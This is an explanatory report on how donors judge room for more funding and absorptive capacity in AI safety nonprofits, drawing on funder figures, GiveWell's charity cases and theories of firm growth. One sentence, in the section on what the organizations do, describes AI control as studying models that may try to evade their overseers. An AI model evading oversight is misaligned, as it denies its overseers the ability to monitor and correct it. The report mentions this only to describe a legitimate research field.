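# Room for More Funding and Absorptive Capacity in AI Safety Organizations

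## AI safety organizations, their funders and the value of an extra dollar

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' intentions. AI companies, universities and government institutes do part of this work. Independent nonprofits do much of the rest, funded mostly by grants from a small number of wealthy donors. Two concepts help those donors decide how much to give. An organization's *room for more funding* is the extra money it could spend in a given period while meeting a stated standard of value. Its *absorptive capacity* is how fast it can turn extra money into good work, given its people, management and equipment. Both matter more now because available funding has grown several-fold in two years.

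### What the organizations do and what they buy

Redwood Research, a research nonprofit, helped found the field of AI control, which studies how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to evade its overseers. METR tests what AI models can do. Its best-known measure is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take a human. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy group that began at Oxford, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that places newcomers with established researchers.

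MATS is also an example of how far such a group can grow. Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, describes its growth in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The funder made its first grant to the future MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 to what was then a side project of some students around Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and admits 4–7% of applicants.

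Salaries are the main expense for most of these groups. For technical groups, the next largest is compute: they rent specialised chips (GPUs) to run experiments and buy tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. Groups also pay for offices, and training programmes pay stipends to their students. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives an unusually clear account of the spending plans of Resolution, a new group working on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It also wants tokens for partly automated theoretical work, and GPUs for small and medium experiments but not for large training runs. At its launch, it was aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

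### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient advises. In September, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported that funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August alone came to $352 million, slightly more than the total for 2025.

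Berger had not predicted this. In a March letter, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff would put time into creating new organizations that could grow later, though he hoped to be wrong. He was the person best placed to know, and even he could not tell in March how much his own staff would find to fund by August. That is a reason for caution about anyone's estimate of how much funding the field can absorb.

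These figures are also commitments, which can cover several years, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 does not mean a billion dollars of research that year. Coefficient's recent renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years. Its latest recommendation for Redwood is more than $70 million over two years, after a $36 million grant in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

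According to *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, Longview Philanthropy recommends grants to donors who give more than $1 million a year and runs its own funds. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, to September 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, puts the money Longview directs at over $60 million in 2025 and about $350 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because the bulletin calculated it by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. This assumes that Longview will direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first, a risky assumption for an adviser to very large donors.

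The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of panels of recommenders. In 2025 it allocated $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026 it planned $20–40 million, with $14–28 million for the main round, where AI projects compete, and $6–12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The fund's AI giving may well have shrunk, therefore, while other funders' grew.

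The Long-Term Future Fund, where individuals with untested ideas could apply for small grants, is closing. EA Funds, the programme that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $43,000 each. *Closing the LTFF* (August 2026) explains that other grantmakers had since entered the field and that the fund's managers had more valuable things to do with their time. Up to three-quarters of the remaining balance will be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expected to handle about $20 million of grants in its first round. The rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and will typically make grants below $150,000.

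| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1bn | Its own projection in September |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Half-year increase, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from $130M in grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Its job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $29M | $14–28M | Budget of the main round, not all for AI |
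| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3M | closing | Successor starts with about $1M |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the source for the rows on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and for the $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses. For example, its figure of $400 million for Coefficient's 2025 giving comes from a count of public grants in two of Coefficient's funds. The bulletin's entries for all funders total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient's giving more than doubles between those years, but its share of the total falls from 72% to 56%.

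The funding is less diverse than the list of funders makes it appear. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and some dollars appear in two rows of the bulletin because one funder gives through another. Some of the funders also support the same organization. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's principal backers.

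### Average value and marginal value

The effect of a donor's gift to one of these groups is its *marginal value*, the good done by the next dollar. This can differ greatly from the average value of the group's funding, which is what the group has achieved per dollar so far and what donors naturally look at when choosing where to give.

Take an invented training programme and count only the capable researchers it produces in a year.

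| Budget | Researchers in total | Average per $1M | Added by the last $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $2M | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| $3M | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| $4M | 64 | 16 | 4 |

The programme has trained 60 researchers on a budget of $3 million, at $50,000 each. A fourth million trains only four more, at $250,000 each, although a donor extrapolating from the past average would expect 20. The programme filled its first places with the strongest applicants and its best mentors, so each expansion has had to settle for slightly weaker ones. Economists call this fall in marginal value as funding rises *diminishing returns*, and EA Forum's *Room for more funding* gives it as the reason estimates from past averages overstate what new money will do.

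The return on each extra dollar can rise before it falls. A programme with five students needs an admissions process and someone to run the office, and both could serve twenty students at little extra cost, so its second million might do more than its first. The average return is a poor guide to when the decline starts, because it stays fairly high long after the marginal return has dropped.

### The funding bar

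Whether the fourth million is worth giving depends on what else the money could do. Suppose the donor knows of another project that would train eight researchers for a million dollars. The programme's third million is still a better use of money than that project because it trains ten researchers, but the fourth is worse because it trains only four. Eight researchers per million is this donor's *funding bar*, the lowest marginal value at which a funder will still make a grant. The programme's average would mislead the donor, because at $4 million it is still 16 researchers per million, twice the bar, even though the last million trains half as many researchers as the other project would.

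A funder with a fixed budget could in principle find its bar by ranking every use of money it knows of and funding them from the top until the money runs out. The last grant it funds sets the bar. Berger describes the same logic across Coefficient's causes, where money should move to the better fund until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. But nobody has a common unit for measuring the value of a policy report and an alignment theorem, so an AI funder's bar depends heavily on judgement.

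A funder with more money makes grants further down its list, so its bar falls, though every grant may still be a good one. Coefficient has accepted this openly in global health, where measurement is easier. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion for grants recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell and acknowledged that more funding lowers their marginal cost-effectiveness. He expected GiveWell to keep finding more highly cost-effective uses than it had money for.

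Under Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why good groups were still short of money if Coefficient had money waiting. The bar is part of the explanation. Alexander named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million with net positive results. Muehlhauser replied that an organization may have net-positive uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient's bar. Both men can be right, just as the fourth million in the example still trains four people. Muehlhauser also gave other explanations, including a shortage of grantmakers, the staff who investigate and recommend grants.

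Berger acknowledges a drawback of thinking only about the bar. Many of Coefficient's best grants were far above it, but they became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organization themselves. A funder that only ranked the proposals it received would have missed them.

### From a neglected problem to a usable grant

*Neglectedness* is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. It is a useful guide for donors because returns diminish. If donors take the best opportunities first, a problem that has received little money should still have excellent ones left, so the next dollar should do more there than in a crowded field. Funders act on this. When Smith asked Berger about the charge that donors like him neglect American democracy, Berger said that Coefficient does spend on the United States, but doesn't spend more partly because the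 area is less neglected than others.

However, low spending implies a high marginal value only if there is something good for the next dollar to fund. AI safety was never more neglected than in 2015, when Coefficient began funding it, but according to Berger, the early work was short of talented people and clarity about what to do. A much larger budget that year would have run into the same shortages. Berger writes that by early 2025, the main obstacles in technical work were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of research directions. EA Funds now argues that the shortage is of organizations that can hire people and run projects.

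Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. That is a tiny workforce for a problem that many of them think could decide humanity's future, yet the bulletin's $1.8 billion for 2026 comes to about $1.3 million per person. Both the headcount and the funding total are uncertain. A Coefficient grantmaker thought the headcount too low, and multi-year commitments inflate the total. On the other hand, many of these people work for AI companies or governments and need no grants. Even with twice the workforce, the figure would be above $600,000 per person. Donations of AI company shares could add large sums to this. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

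Coefficient's largest AI safety grant gives Resolution $108 million in firm funding and up to $52 million more, depending on how well the group hires and how much compute it needs. There is similar uncertainty across the field about how much additional money organizations working on a neglected cause can use well.

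## What room for more funding means

The term comes from GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, mostly in global health. GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009) describes a donor who has found a charity with a proven, cheap programme but still doesn't know whether more money will produce more of it. GiveWell's early cases concern surgery and mosquito nets, where an outsider can count what the money bought, which is rarely possible in AI safety.

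### A charity short of surgeons

Smile Train pays for operations on children born with a cleft lip or palate. Charts on its website implied a price of $250 per operation, so a donor would naturally assume that another $250 would pay for another operation. GiveWell's *Smile Train* compared the charts with the charity's tax return. The charity reported 90,000 to 95,000 operations for 2008 and annual expenses of about $85 million, or roughly $900 per operation. Less than half the money went directly to surgery. $23.6 million paid for free materials about cleft conditions. Some of the money went in grants to groups that flew American surgeons abroad, a model that Smile Train's charts presented as too costly.

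A donor replied in the comments that training, equipment and travel are part of what an operation costs, which is a fair answer to the $900 figure. But Smile Train had told the post's author in 2006 that doctors were in short supply and that it was already paying for as many $250 operations as it could. Another $250 would therefore not buy another operation, at least until the charity had trained more surgeons.

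Smile Train later tried to give large unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of inventing tens of thousands of surgeries. As GiveWell pointed out, this is hard to explain unless Smile Train had more money than its own core programme could use.

A charity can also lack room for more funding because someone else is paying. The Aravind Eye Care System in India covers its free operations with fees from paying patients, so donations go to other things, such as spectacles and food. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could afford the best possible response. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the need was dire, but many of the main obstacles were logistical, and GiveWell thought the number of nonprofits on the ground might be making things worse.

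### Why earmarking a gift settles little

GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) explains why restricting a gift to surgery often fails to solve this problem.

Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year on surgery, $4 million of it from unrestricted gifts. A donor gives $1 million for surgery alone. The charity puts that million toward surgery, moves $1 million of its unrestricted money to printing leaflets, and still spends $10 million on surgery. The accounts correctly show the donor's money going to surgeons, but the effect of the gift was more leaflets. Economists call money *fungible* when one dollar can replace another in this way. If the donor had given $6 million, the charity could have moved only its $4 million of unrestricted money, so the surgery budget would have had to rise by $2 million.

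An earmark therefore works only if it is larger than the unrestricted money already in the programme and the programme can use more. An earmark for Smile Train's surgery programme would have failed however large it was, because the programme could not use more money. GiveWell's *Room for more funding and fungibility* (2010) quotes a fundraiser who recommended the practice to other charities, calling restrictions on gifts "an accounting issue".

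The philosopher Toby Ord objected that charities are not so ruthless, and guessed that perhaps half would let an earmarked gift raise a programme's budget even when they could offset it by moving other money out. GiveWell answered that charities have little reason to let the budget rise, since one that already spends enough on a popular programme to advertise it gains almost nothing by spending more. Neither had direct evidence of what charities do. GiveWell had found from large charities' accounts that most held a good deal of unrestricted money, which shows that they could shift funds but not that they do.

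GiveWell's rule of thumb was for donors to find an organization whose priorities they accept and give without restrictions. A large foundation can also offer enough money to create a project that would not otherwise exist, as Coefficient does when it recruits a founder.

Gifts are also fungible across years. If donors give a charity more than it can use this year, GiveWell becomes more likely to recommend that it receive less next year, so the surplus in effect pays for whatever GiveWell recommends instead. Something similar could happen in AI safety when one large funder tops up a group's funding to a level the funder has already chosen. A small gift to such a group may mainly save the large funder money.

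### Scenario analysis

In late 2009 GiveWell began asking charities what they would do at several levels of unrestricted funding. GiveWell's *VillageReach’s answer to the “room for more funding” question* describes the first good answer, from a charity that improved vaccine delivery in Mozambique.

VillageReach had enough money to expand into one of two areas. Another $400,000 would let it enter both over the next year, and it would need a further $1.2 million over three years to keep going. After that it planned to enter more provinces at about $1 million a year. GiveWell expected to see VillageReach planning further expansion if new donations exceeded $1.5 million. If they exceeded $2.5 million within a year, GiveWell would probably suspend its recommendation, because VillageReach would have all the money it could use productively.

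The numbers were projections, and GiveWell expected errors. They were useful because anyone could later see how much VillageReach had raised and check whether it had done what it said it would. By early 2011, VillageReach had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over several years.

GiveWell initially thought that almost any charity could produce such an analysis fairly simply. In its later guide to the subject, GiveWell explains that the work takes a lot of time for both the charity and GiveWell, so it does this work only for groups it already considers highly promising.

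### The Against Malaria Foundation's idle millions

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for insecticide-treated bednets. GiveWell ranked it first in late 2011 and over the next two years traced $10.6 million of donations to that ranking. AMF spent about $1 million of this on a distribution in Malawi and held most of the rest while it looked for somewhere to use it.

The donations had changed AMF's task. It had been funding distributions of up to a few hundred thousand nets, which other nonprofits carried out. Now it had enough money for about four million nets and had to negotiate with national governments. Those governments could turn to much larger funders, and AMF required unusually detailed public reporting while offering little money for anything except nets. In November 2013, GiveWell announced in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*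 that it would not recommend more donations until AMF had committed most of its money.

AMF disagreed. It said that it could distribute every net it could buy if it tolerated high rates of theft, but that it was unwilling to do so. By its own account, then, AMF was waiting because it could not yet spend the money to its own standard.

GiveWell also thought that the money it was likely to raise would make the problem worse, because AMF would have to find more distributions without becoming a noticeably more attractive partner. A much larger sum, around $30–40 million, might have helped, because AMF could then have supplied an entire country by itself.

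Giving What We Can, which also recommends charities, kept AMF on its list. Its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) reports that AMF was highly confident it would allocate all its money within six months and wanted another $5 million for deals it would have to decide on by March. GiveWell itself thought AMF was more likely than not to meet the six-month deadline. The two evaluators disagreed mainly about whether donors should wait to see if it did. AMF argued that nets bought a little later would do about as much good. If that is right, the delay did less harm than GiveWell's withdrawal of its recommendation suggests.

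In 2014 AMF began to sign distribution agreements. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets* describes one in the Democratic Republic of Congo, worth about $2 million, which was not enough to restore GiveWell's recommendation. By the end of the year AMF had committed about $8.4 million, and GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* put it back on the list. AMF reported possible distributions worth $36 million, but GiveWell set a target of $10 million in new donations because AMF had finished only two large distributions, both in the same area with the same partner. Meeting the target would give AMF about twice as much available money as it had committed that year.

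### Ranking gaps instead of charities

By 2015 GiveWell's top charities could together use well over $100 million, and Good Ventures was ready to give much more, so a single figure for each charity was no longer enough. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) divides each charity's room for more funding into types.

*Capacity-relevant* funding helps an organization develop, beyond paying for more of its programme. It might pay for fundraising staff or for entering a new country and learning how to work there. It might also prevent a contraction that would damage later growth.

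*Incentive* funding ensured that every top charity received at least $1 million because of GiveWell's recommendation, so that other groups would have a reason to meet its criteria.

*Execution* funding only pays for more of the core programme. GiveWell split it into levels according to the chance that a shortage of money would hold the charity back in the coming year:

- Level 1: with less than this amount, the charity is more likely than not to find money a bottleneck.
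- Level 2: with this amount, there is about an 80% chance that money will not be a bottleneck.
- Level 3: with this amount, there is about a 95% chance that money will not be a bottleneck.

AMF, for example, was negotiating five deals in four countries, worth $70.4 million in total, and could continue negotiating only if it held the money. It had $18.5 million and expected another $1.6 million from donors whom GiveWell had not influenced, which left a gap of $50.3 million. The first $6.5 million of that gap was capacity-relevant because it would let AMF expand into a fifth country with a fifth partner. The other $43.8 million was execution funding at Level 1.

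The table gives the gaps for all four charities, with GiveWell's priority in brackets. Each execution figure is the extra money needed to move up to that level.

| Charity | Incentive | Capacity-relevant | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | – | $6.5M (1) | $43.8M (2) | $24.0M (3) | $24.0M (4) |
| Deworm the World | – | $7.6M (1) | already covered | $3.2M (2) | $8.2M (4) |
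| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | $1.0M (1) | – | $4.9M (3) | $11.6M (4) | $8.8M (5) |
| GiveDirectly | $1.0M (1) | $8.8M (2) | $24.8M (5) | $20.9M (6) | $28.6M (7) |

GiveWell estimated that AMF and Deworm the World did about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, and that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative did about five times as much. Multiplying those figures by the chance that the charity will need the money roughly reproduces GiveWell's ranking of the execution gaps. A dollar in AMF's Level 2 gap has a 20% to 50% chance of being needed that year, so it is worth two to five times a dollar of cash transfers. A dollar in the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative's Level 1 gap has at least a 50% chance, so it is worth 2.5 to five times a dollar of cash transfers. GiveWell put both gaps at priority 3. The calculation undervalues money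 at the higher levels, because what a charity doesn't need this year is usually still available the next.

GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give $44.4 million, starting from the top of the ranking. This filled Deworm the World's highest-ranked funding gaps but left AMF with a $27.5 million gap at Level 1. GiveWell therefore ranked AMF first and Deworm the World third for ordinary donors, though it had rated the quality of their programmes equally.

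AMF's $50.3 million funding gap depended on deals that might never close, and AMF had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015. GiveWell called funding AMF a reasonable but risky bet. AMF needed money in hand to open negotiations, so part of any donation paid for the chance to negotiate.

### A threshold or a curve

In 2017 Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism distinguished two models that donors had been mixing up. One is the *funding gap*, which the Effective Altruism Concepts website defines as the difference between the funding an organization has and the amount at which it would have no room for more. The other is the *returns function*, a curve that gives the organization's impact at each level of funding.

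If V(F) is the good an organization does in a year with total funding F, the marginal value of money is the slope of V. If returns diminish throughout, the slope falls to the funder's bar at some funding level F*, and the funding gap is F* minus the funding the organization already expects.

In the invented training programme described earlier, successive millions train 30, 20, 10 and 4 researchers. If the programme expects $1 million and the bar is eight researchers per million, its gap is $2 million. That figure does not show that the first of those two millions trains twice as many people as the second, and it treats the fourth million as worthless. The gap is also sensitive to small changes in the bar near ten researchers per million. With the same curve, it is $1 million at a bar of 11 and $2 million at a bar of nine.

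In *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns*, Dalton and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued that the curve is generally a clearer and more accurate model, and they doubted that an organization's returns usually drop steeply at any one point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built its grant process around such curves.

But a curve can also mislead, particularly a smooth one. In 2013 GiveWell thought that a few million dollars more would make AMF's position harder and that $30–40 million might make it easier. A large donor would have learned very little from the slope at AMF's funding level at the time. With a curve of that shape, the donor has to compare totals and ask whether a gift of size g adds at least g times the bar. Many small gifts can each fail that test but pass it together.

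The curve also depends on when the organization learns about the money. A group that knows in January that it will have $5 million can hire for a new project. If the last $2 million arrives as a surprise in small amounts over the year, it will probably go to the next item on the group's existing list. The total is the same but the results can differ, so a curve means little unless we know which case it describes.

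The larger difficulty is that nobody observes a returns function. An organization operates at only one level of funding in any year, so its returns at other levels are guesses. AMF's $50.3 million at least came from a list of deals that an outsider could check individually. A gap is a good enough model where there is a real step, such as a distribution that goes ahead only with full funding. For an ordinary growing organization, a rough curve is a better model. GiveWell's 2015 scheme is a compromise that approximates a curve with a few steps.

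### The period and the bar

GiveWell (2021) defined room for more funding as the sum of the opportunities it had found at or above a chosen level of cost-effectiveness. In its example, two possible grants would each spend $5 million on malaria medication, one in Chad and one in Burkina Faso, at eight times the value of cash transfers. A third would give out $20 million in cash in Nigeria. With the same three grants available, the room is $10 million if the bar is eight times the value of cash transfers and $30 million if the bar is one.

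GiveWell's actual figures show the same pattern. In 2021 it expected to find $400 million of grants at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and another $50 million of grants between five and eight times as cost-effective. It had about $560 million available. It could have lowered its bar until it had spent all the money, but it planned to hold the remainder because it expected to find better grants within a few years.

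In 2026, with more to spend, GiveWell lowered its funding bar to six times its benchmark, from the eight times it had set the previous November. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may add around $90 million of grants in 2026. GiveWell tries to set its bar where it can fund everything above it, so more money lowers the bar, which creates more room. A claim that a field has room for a billion dollars may therefore reflect the funders' budgets as much as the field itself. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants averaged 16 times the benchmark, twice the bar at the time, so the average is again a poor guide to the margin.

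Any estimate of room for more funding also includes only the opportunities someone has found. GiveWell wrote in 2021 that its main obstacle was having too few researchers to identify good opportunities, not a lack of opportunities. It had 22 researchers then, and GiveWell (2026) reports 85. Some opportunities are also too small to be worth a large funder's time. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* points out that assessing ten groups that can each use $1 million takes about ten times as much work as assessing one that can use $10 million. Good small groups can therefore lack funding even in a field that appears to have plenty of money, and a donor who assumes that large funders have already funded everything worthwhile will miss them.

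Room for more funding depends on the period as much as on the bar. In the second quarter of 2021, donors gave $14 million to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. GiveWell allocated $9.4 million of it to New Incentives, which pays parents in Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated. GiveWell's *Allocation of Funds Donated to the Top Charities Fund in Q2 2021* (2021) explains that AMF and another malaria charity also had substantial room but did not need the money yet. The two malaria charities split the remaining $4.6 million.

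AMF's later history shows how much a charity's room for more funding can change over a longer period. In August, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reported a $276 million grant to AMF for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2027 through 2029, an average of $92 million a year for one country. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that AMF could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, roughly four times everything it has ever raised. That figure deserves some suspicion because it is a charity's estimate of its own room, but AMF's funding limit in 2013 was clearly not permanent.

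In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, Lewars (2026) argues that donors should stop describing charities as "full", because almost any project can absorb more money. He prefers to speak of a price. GiveWell has fully funded AMF's work in the Democratic Republic of Congo at about 16 times its benchmark. If AMF's next project comes in at 12 times the benchmark, it will still be twice as good as the bar requires. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a fund and an advisory business for large donors, but his point about the word "full" still holds.

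### Figures that look similar

Organizations publish several other numbers that donors can mistake for room for more funding.

A *budget shortfall* is the money missing from an existing plan. When GiveWell first asked VillageReach for a funding gap analysis, the charity reported the minimum it needed to continue its activities, but GiveWell wanted to know the most that VillageReach could use productively. An organization may have excellent plans that it has never budgeted for, and so have no shortfall. It may also have a large shortfall because it is struggling to sustain work that doesn't meet a funder's standard.

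A *fundraising target* is what managers hope to raise. It depends partly on how generous they think donors are, and it is seldom zero. GiveWell almost never meets a charity whose representatives say they have enough money.

*Months of reserves* are the money in the bank divided by monthly spending. A group with $6 million that spends $500,000 a month has 12 months of reserves, enough to pay its staff for a year if donations stopped. A donor can't judge from this number whether the next hire would be any good. Large reserves can mean that a group has run out of useful things to do, as GiveWell feared with AMF. But AMF also had to hold cash before it could negotiate.

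*Ability to spend* is the easiest to confuse with room for more funding. GiveDirectly could use more than $80 million in 2015, and almost nobody doubted that it could hand out the cash. But GiveWell left it out of the total in 2021 because GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar was well above its estimate for cash transfers, so by that standard GiveDirectly had no room for more funding.

### When the output is research

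These definitions also apply to AI safety groups, but the measurements mostly do not. AMF can spend extra money on nets much like the ones it has already bought, whereas a research group always has to spend it on something new, because publishing the same paper twice isn't useful.

In 2009, a commenter asked GiveWell what would happen if a charity with one excellent programme spent an unrestricted gift on its next idea, and that idea and the nine after it failed. GiveWell replied that it was willing to recommend a charity that would spend donations on new projects if the charity had succeeded before, had plans that were credible in light of that success, and could document its work well enough for outsiders to learn how the projects turned out. Donors also needed to know what the plans were, unless the charity had succeeded at so many different things that they would bet on whatever it did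 next. A funder has to judge a research group in much the same way, with far more weight on the people than on the programme.

The funding bar is also harder to apply in AI safety. GiveWell can compare bednets with cash transfers, though with uncertainty, because both have measurable effects on poor people's lives. AI safety funders have no such benchmark, so two competent grantmakers could disagree about whether the same group has room for $2 million or $20 million.

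GiveWell's distinction between capacity-relevant and execution funding is also hard to apply to research groups. Most of a research group's money pays for people, and a new senior researcher both does research now and makes it possible to take on more juniors later. Nearly every large grant is therefore capacity-relevant to some degree, which makes the label less useful for deciding which funding should come first. The conditional part of Coefficient's grant to Resolution addresses some of the uncertainty in another way, similar to GiveWell's scenario analysis but with money committed.

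Excess funding is also harder to detect in research. When the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) had more money than it could use well, the surplus stayed in its bank account, where GiveWell could see it and ask questions. AMF's standard of no large losses of nets stopped it from spending the money. A research group can nearly always hire someone and start another project, so it will spend its money on schedule even when it has too few good ideas or good supervisors to use it well. The extra spending then produces weaker papers, and it may be years before anyone can tell.

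## What absorptive capacity means and how it limits growth

Room for more funding is the amount of money an organization can use well in a given period. Absorptive capacity limits how fast that amount can rise from one period to the next. A group that can use $5 million well this year and $7 million next year can absorb $2 million of growth in a year, or 40%. A research group of 20 people may deserve to grow to 100 and still use the money poorly if funding for all 80 new people arrives at once. The Against Malaria Foundation lacked room for more funding in 2013, but this turned out to be a limit on how fast it could grow, not on how large it could become.

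Writers on firms, innovation and foreign aid have each used a version of this idea, and they meant different things by it.

### Managers who have to train managers

When the economist Edith Penrose published *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* in 1959, economists mostly asked how large a firm could become before it grew inefficient. She had spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large chemicals maker (Langlois 2024, *Edith Penrose*). The executives she met worried less about being big than about the strain of getting bigger, according to a review, *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. She therefore asked how fast a firm can grow.

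A growing firm needs more managers, but it can't hire people who already know how the firm works and have experience of working together. Its current managers have to greet the newcomers, settle them in and teach them (Mahoney, 2009, *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*), which takes time away from running the firm and planning its expansion. The number of managers a firm has today therefore limits how many it can add next year, however much money it has. A firm that expands faster than this becomes less efficient.

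Penrose's limit restricts how fast a firm can grow but sets no maximum size. Once the newcomers know the work, they can train others, and the managers who planned the last expansion are free to plan another. Economists later called the limit the *Penrose effect*. A firm that grows quickly in one period should therefore tend to grow more slowly in the next.

The evidence for this is mixed. The review describes Shen's 1970 study of 4,000 manufacturing plants in Massachusetts, which found that plants that grew faster in one period tended to grow more slowly in the next. This fits Penrose's theory, but luck would produce the same pattern, since unusually good years are usually followed by worse ones. Gander's 1991 study of US industries found diminishing returns to managers in 1977–1980 but not in 1983–1986. In 2003 Tan found that Japanese firms that had grown fast in the United States did not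 slow down afterwards. Later work by Tan and Mahoney may explain why, as it found that firms that sent more managers from Japan at the start were able to keep growing. This is consistent with Penrose's theory, because those firms had brought experienced people with them.

Law firms are a closer comparison for research groups, because partners supervise junior lawyers much as senior researchers supervise junior ones. Kor and Leblebici (2005, *Strategic Management Journal*) studied large American law firms between 1995 and 1999. Having many juniors per partner was profitable, and so was expanding into new areas of law or new cities, but firms that did a lot of both at once earned significantly less per partner. This is probably because the same partners had to train the juniors and coordinate the new offices and specialties.

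A safety group that doubles its junior staff while opening a new line of research may run into the same problem. But the law firms chose their own strategies, so other differences between the ambitious firms and the rest could explain part of the result. Law firms also learn about their mistakes from their profits, and a nonprofit has no equivalent figure.

Some organizations get around the limit by relying on managers they don't employ. The review cites two studies, by Thompson and by Shane, which found that American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets. MATS similarly places newcomers with established researchers. Because it doesn't have to employ every supervisor itself, it can grow faster than its own staff alone would allow, though this doesn't immediately give the field more supervisors.

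### Knowledge that a group cannot quickly buy

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They were writing about absorbing knowledge, not money. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company's own research also helps its staff understand research done elsewhere.

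Cohen and Levinthal's point about hiring matters most to a funder. They considered whether a firm could buy absorptive capacity by recruiting people, paying consultants or acquiring another company, and thought this would have limited success when the new knowledge had to fit in with the firm's other work. Much of what a researcher needs to know, such as who can help with which problem, comes only from working there. They cite Lee and Allen's 1982 finding that new technical staff took considerable time to integrate, particularly in product and process development. A distinguished researcher who joins a safety group may similarly need months before supervising anyone well.

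Absorptive capacity in this sense also accumulates. A firm that already knows a field can learn more about it more easily and is better at judging which developments are important. If it stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call *lockout*. This gives funders some reason to pay for a group to learn a new area before it has a definite project there, although the argument was about companies and their research budgets.

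Cohen and Levinthal also warn that staff with the same specialised background communicate easily but can miss useful ideas from elsewhere. A group that grows only by promoting its own trainees takes this risk, so an outside hire can be worthwhile even if they start slowly.

### How much investment a country can use

Development economists asked how much capital a poor country could use. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Adler (1965) tried to define precisely a term that aid officials were using loosely. He defined absorptive capacity as the amount of investment a country can make at an acceptable rate of return, given its existing supply of "co-operant factors". These are the complementary inputs required for investment to produce results, such as workers with the right skills.

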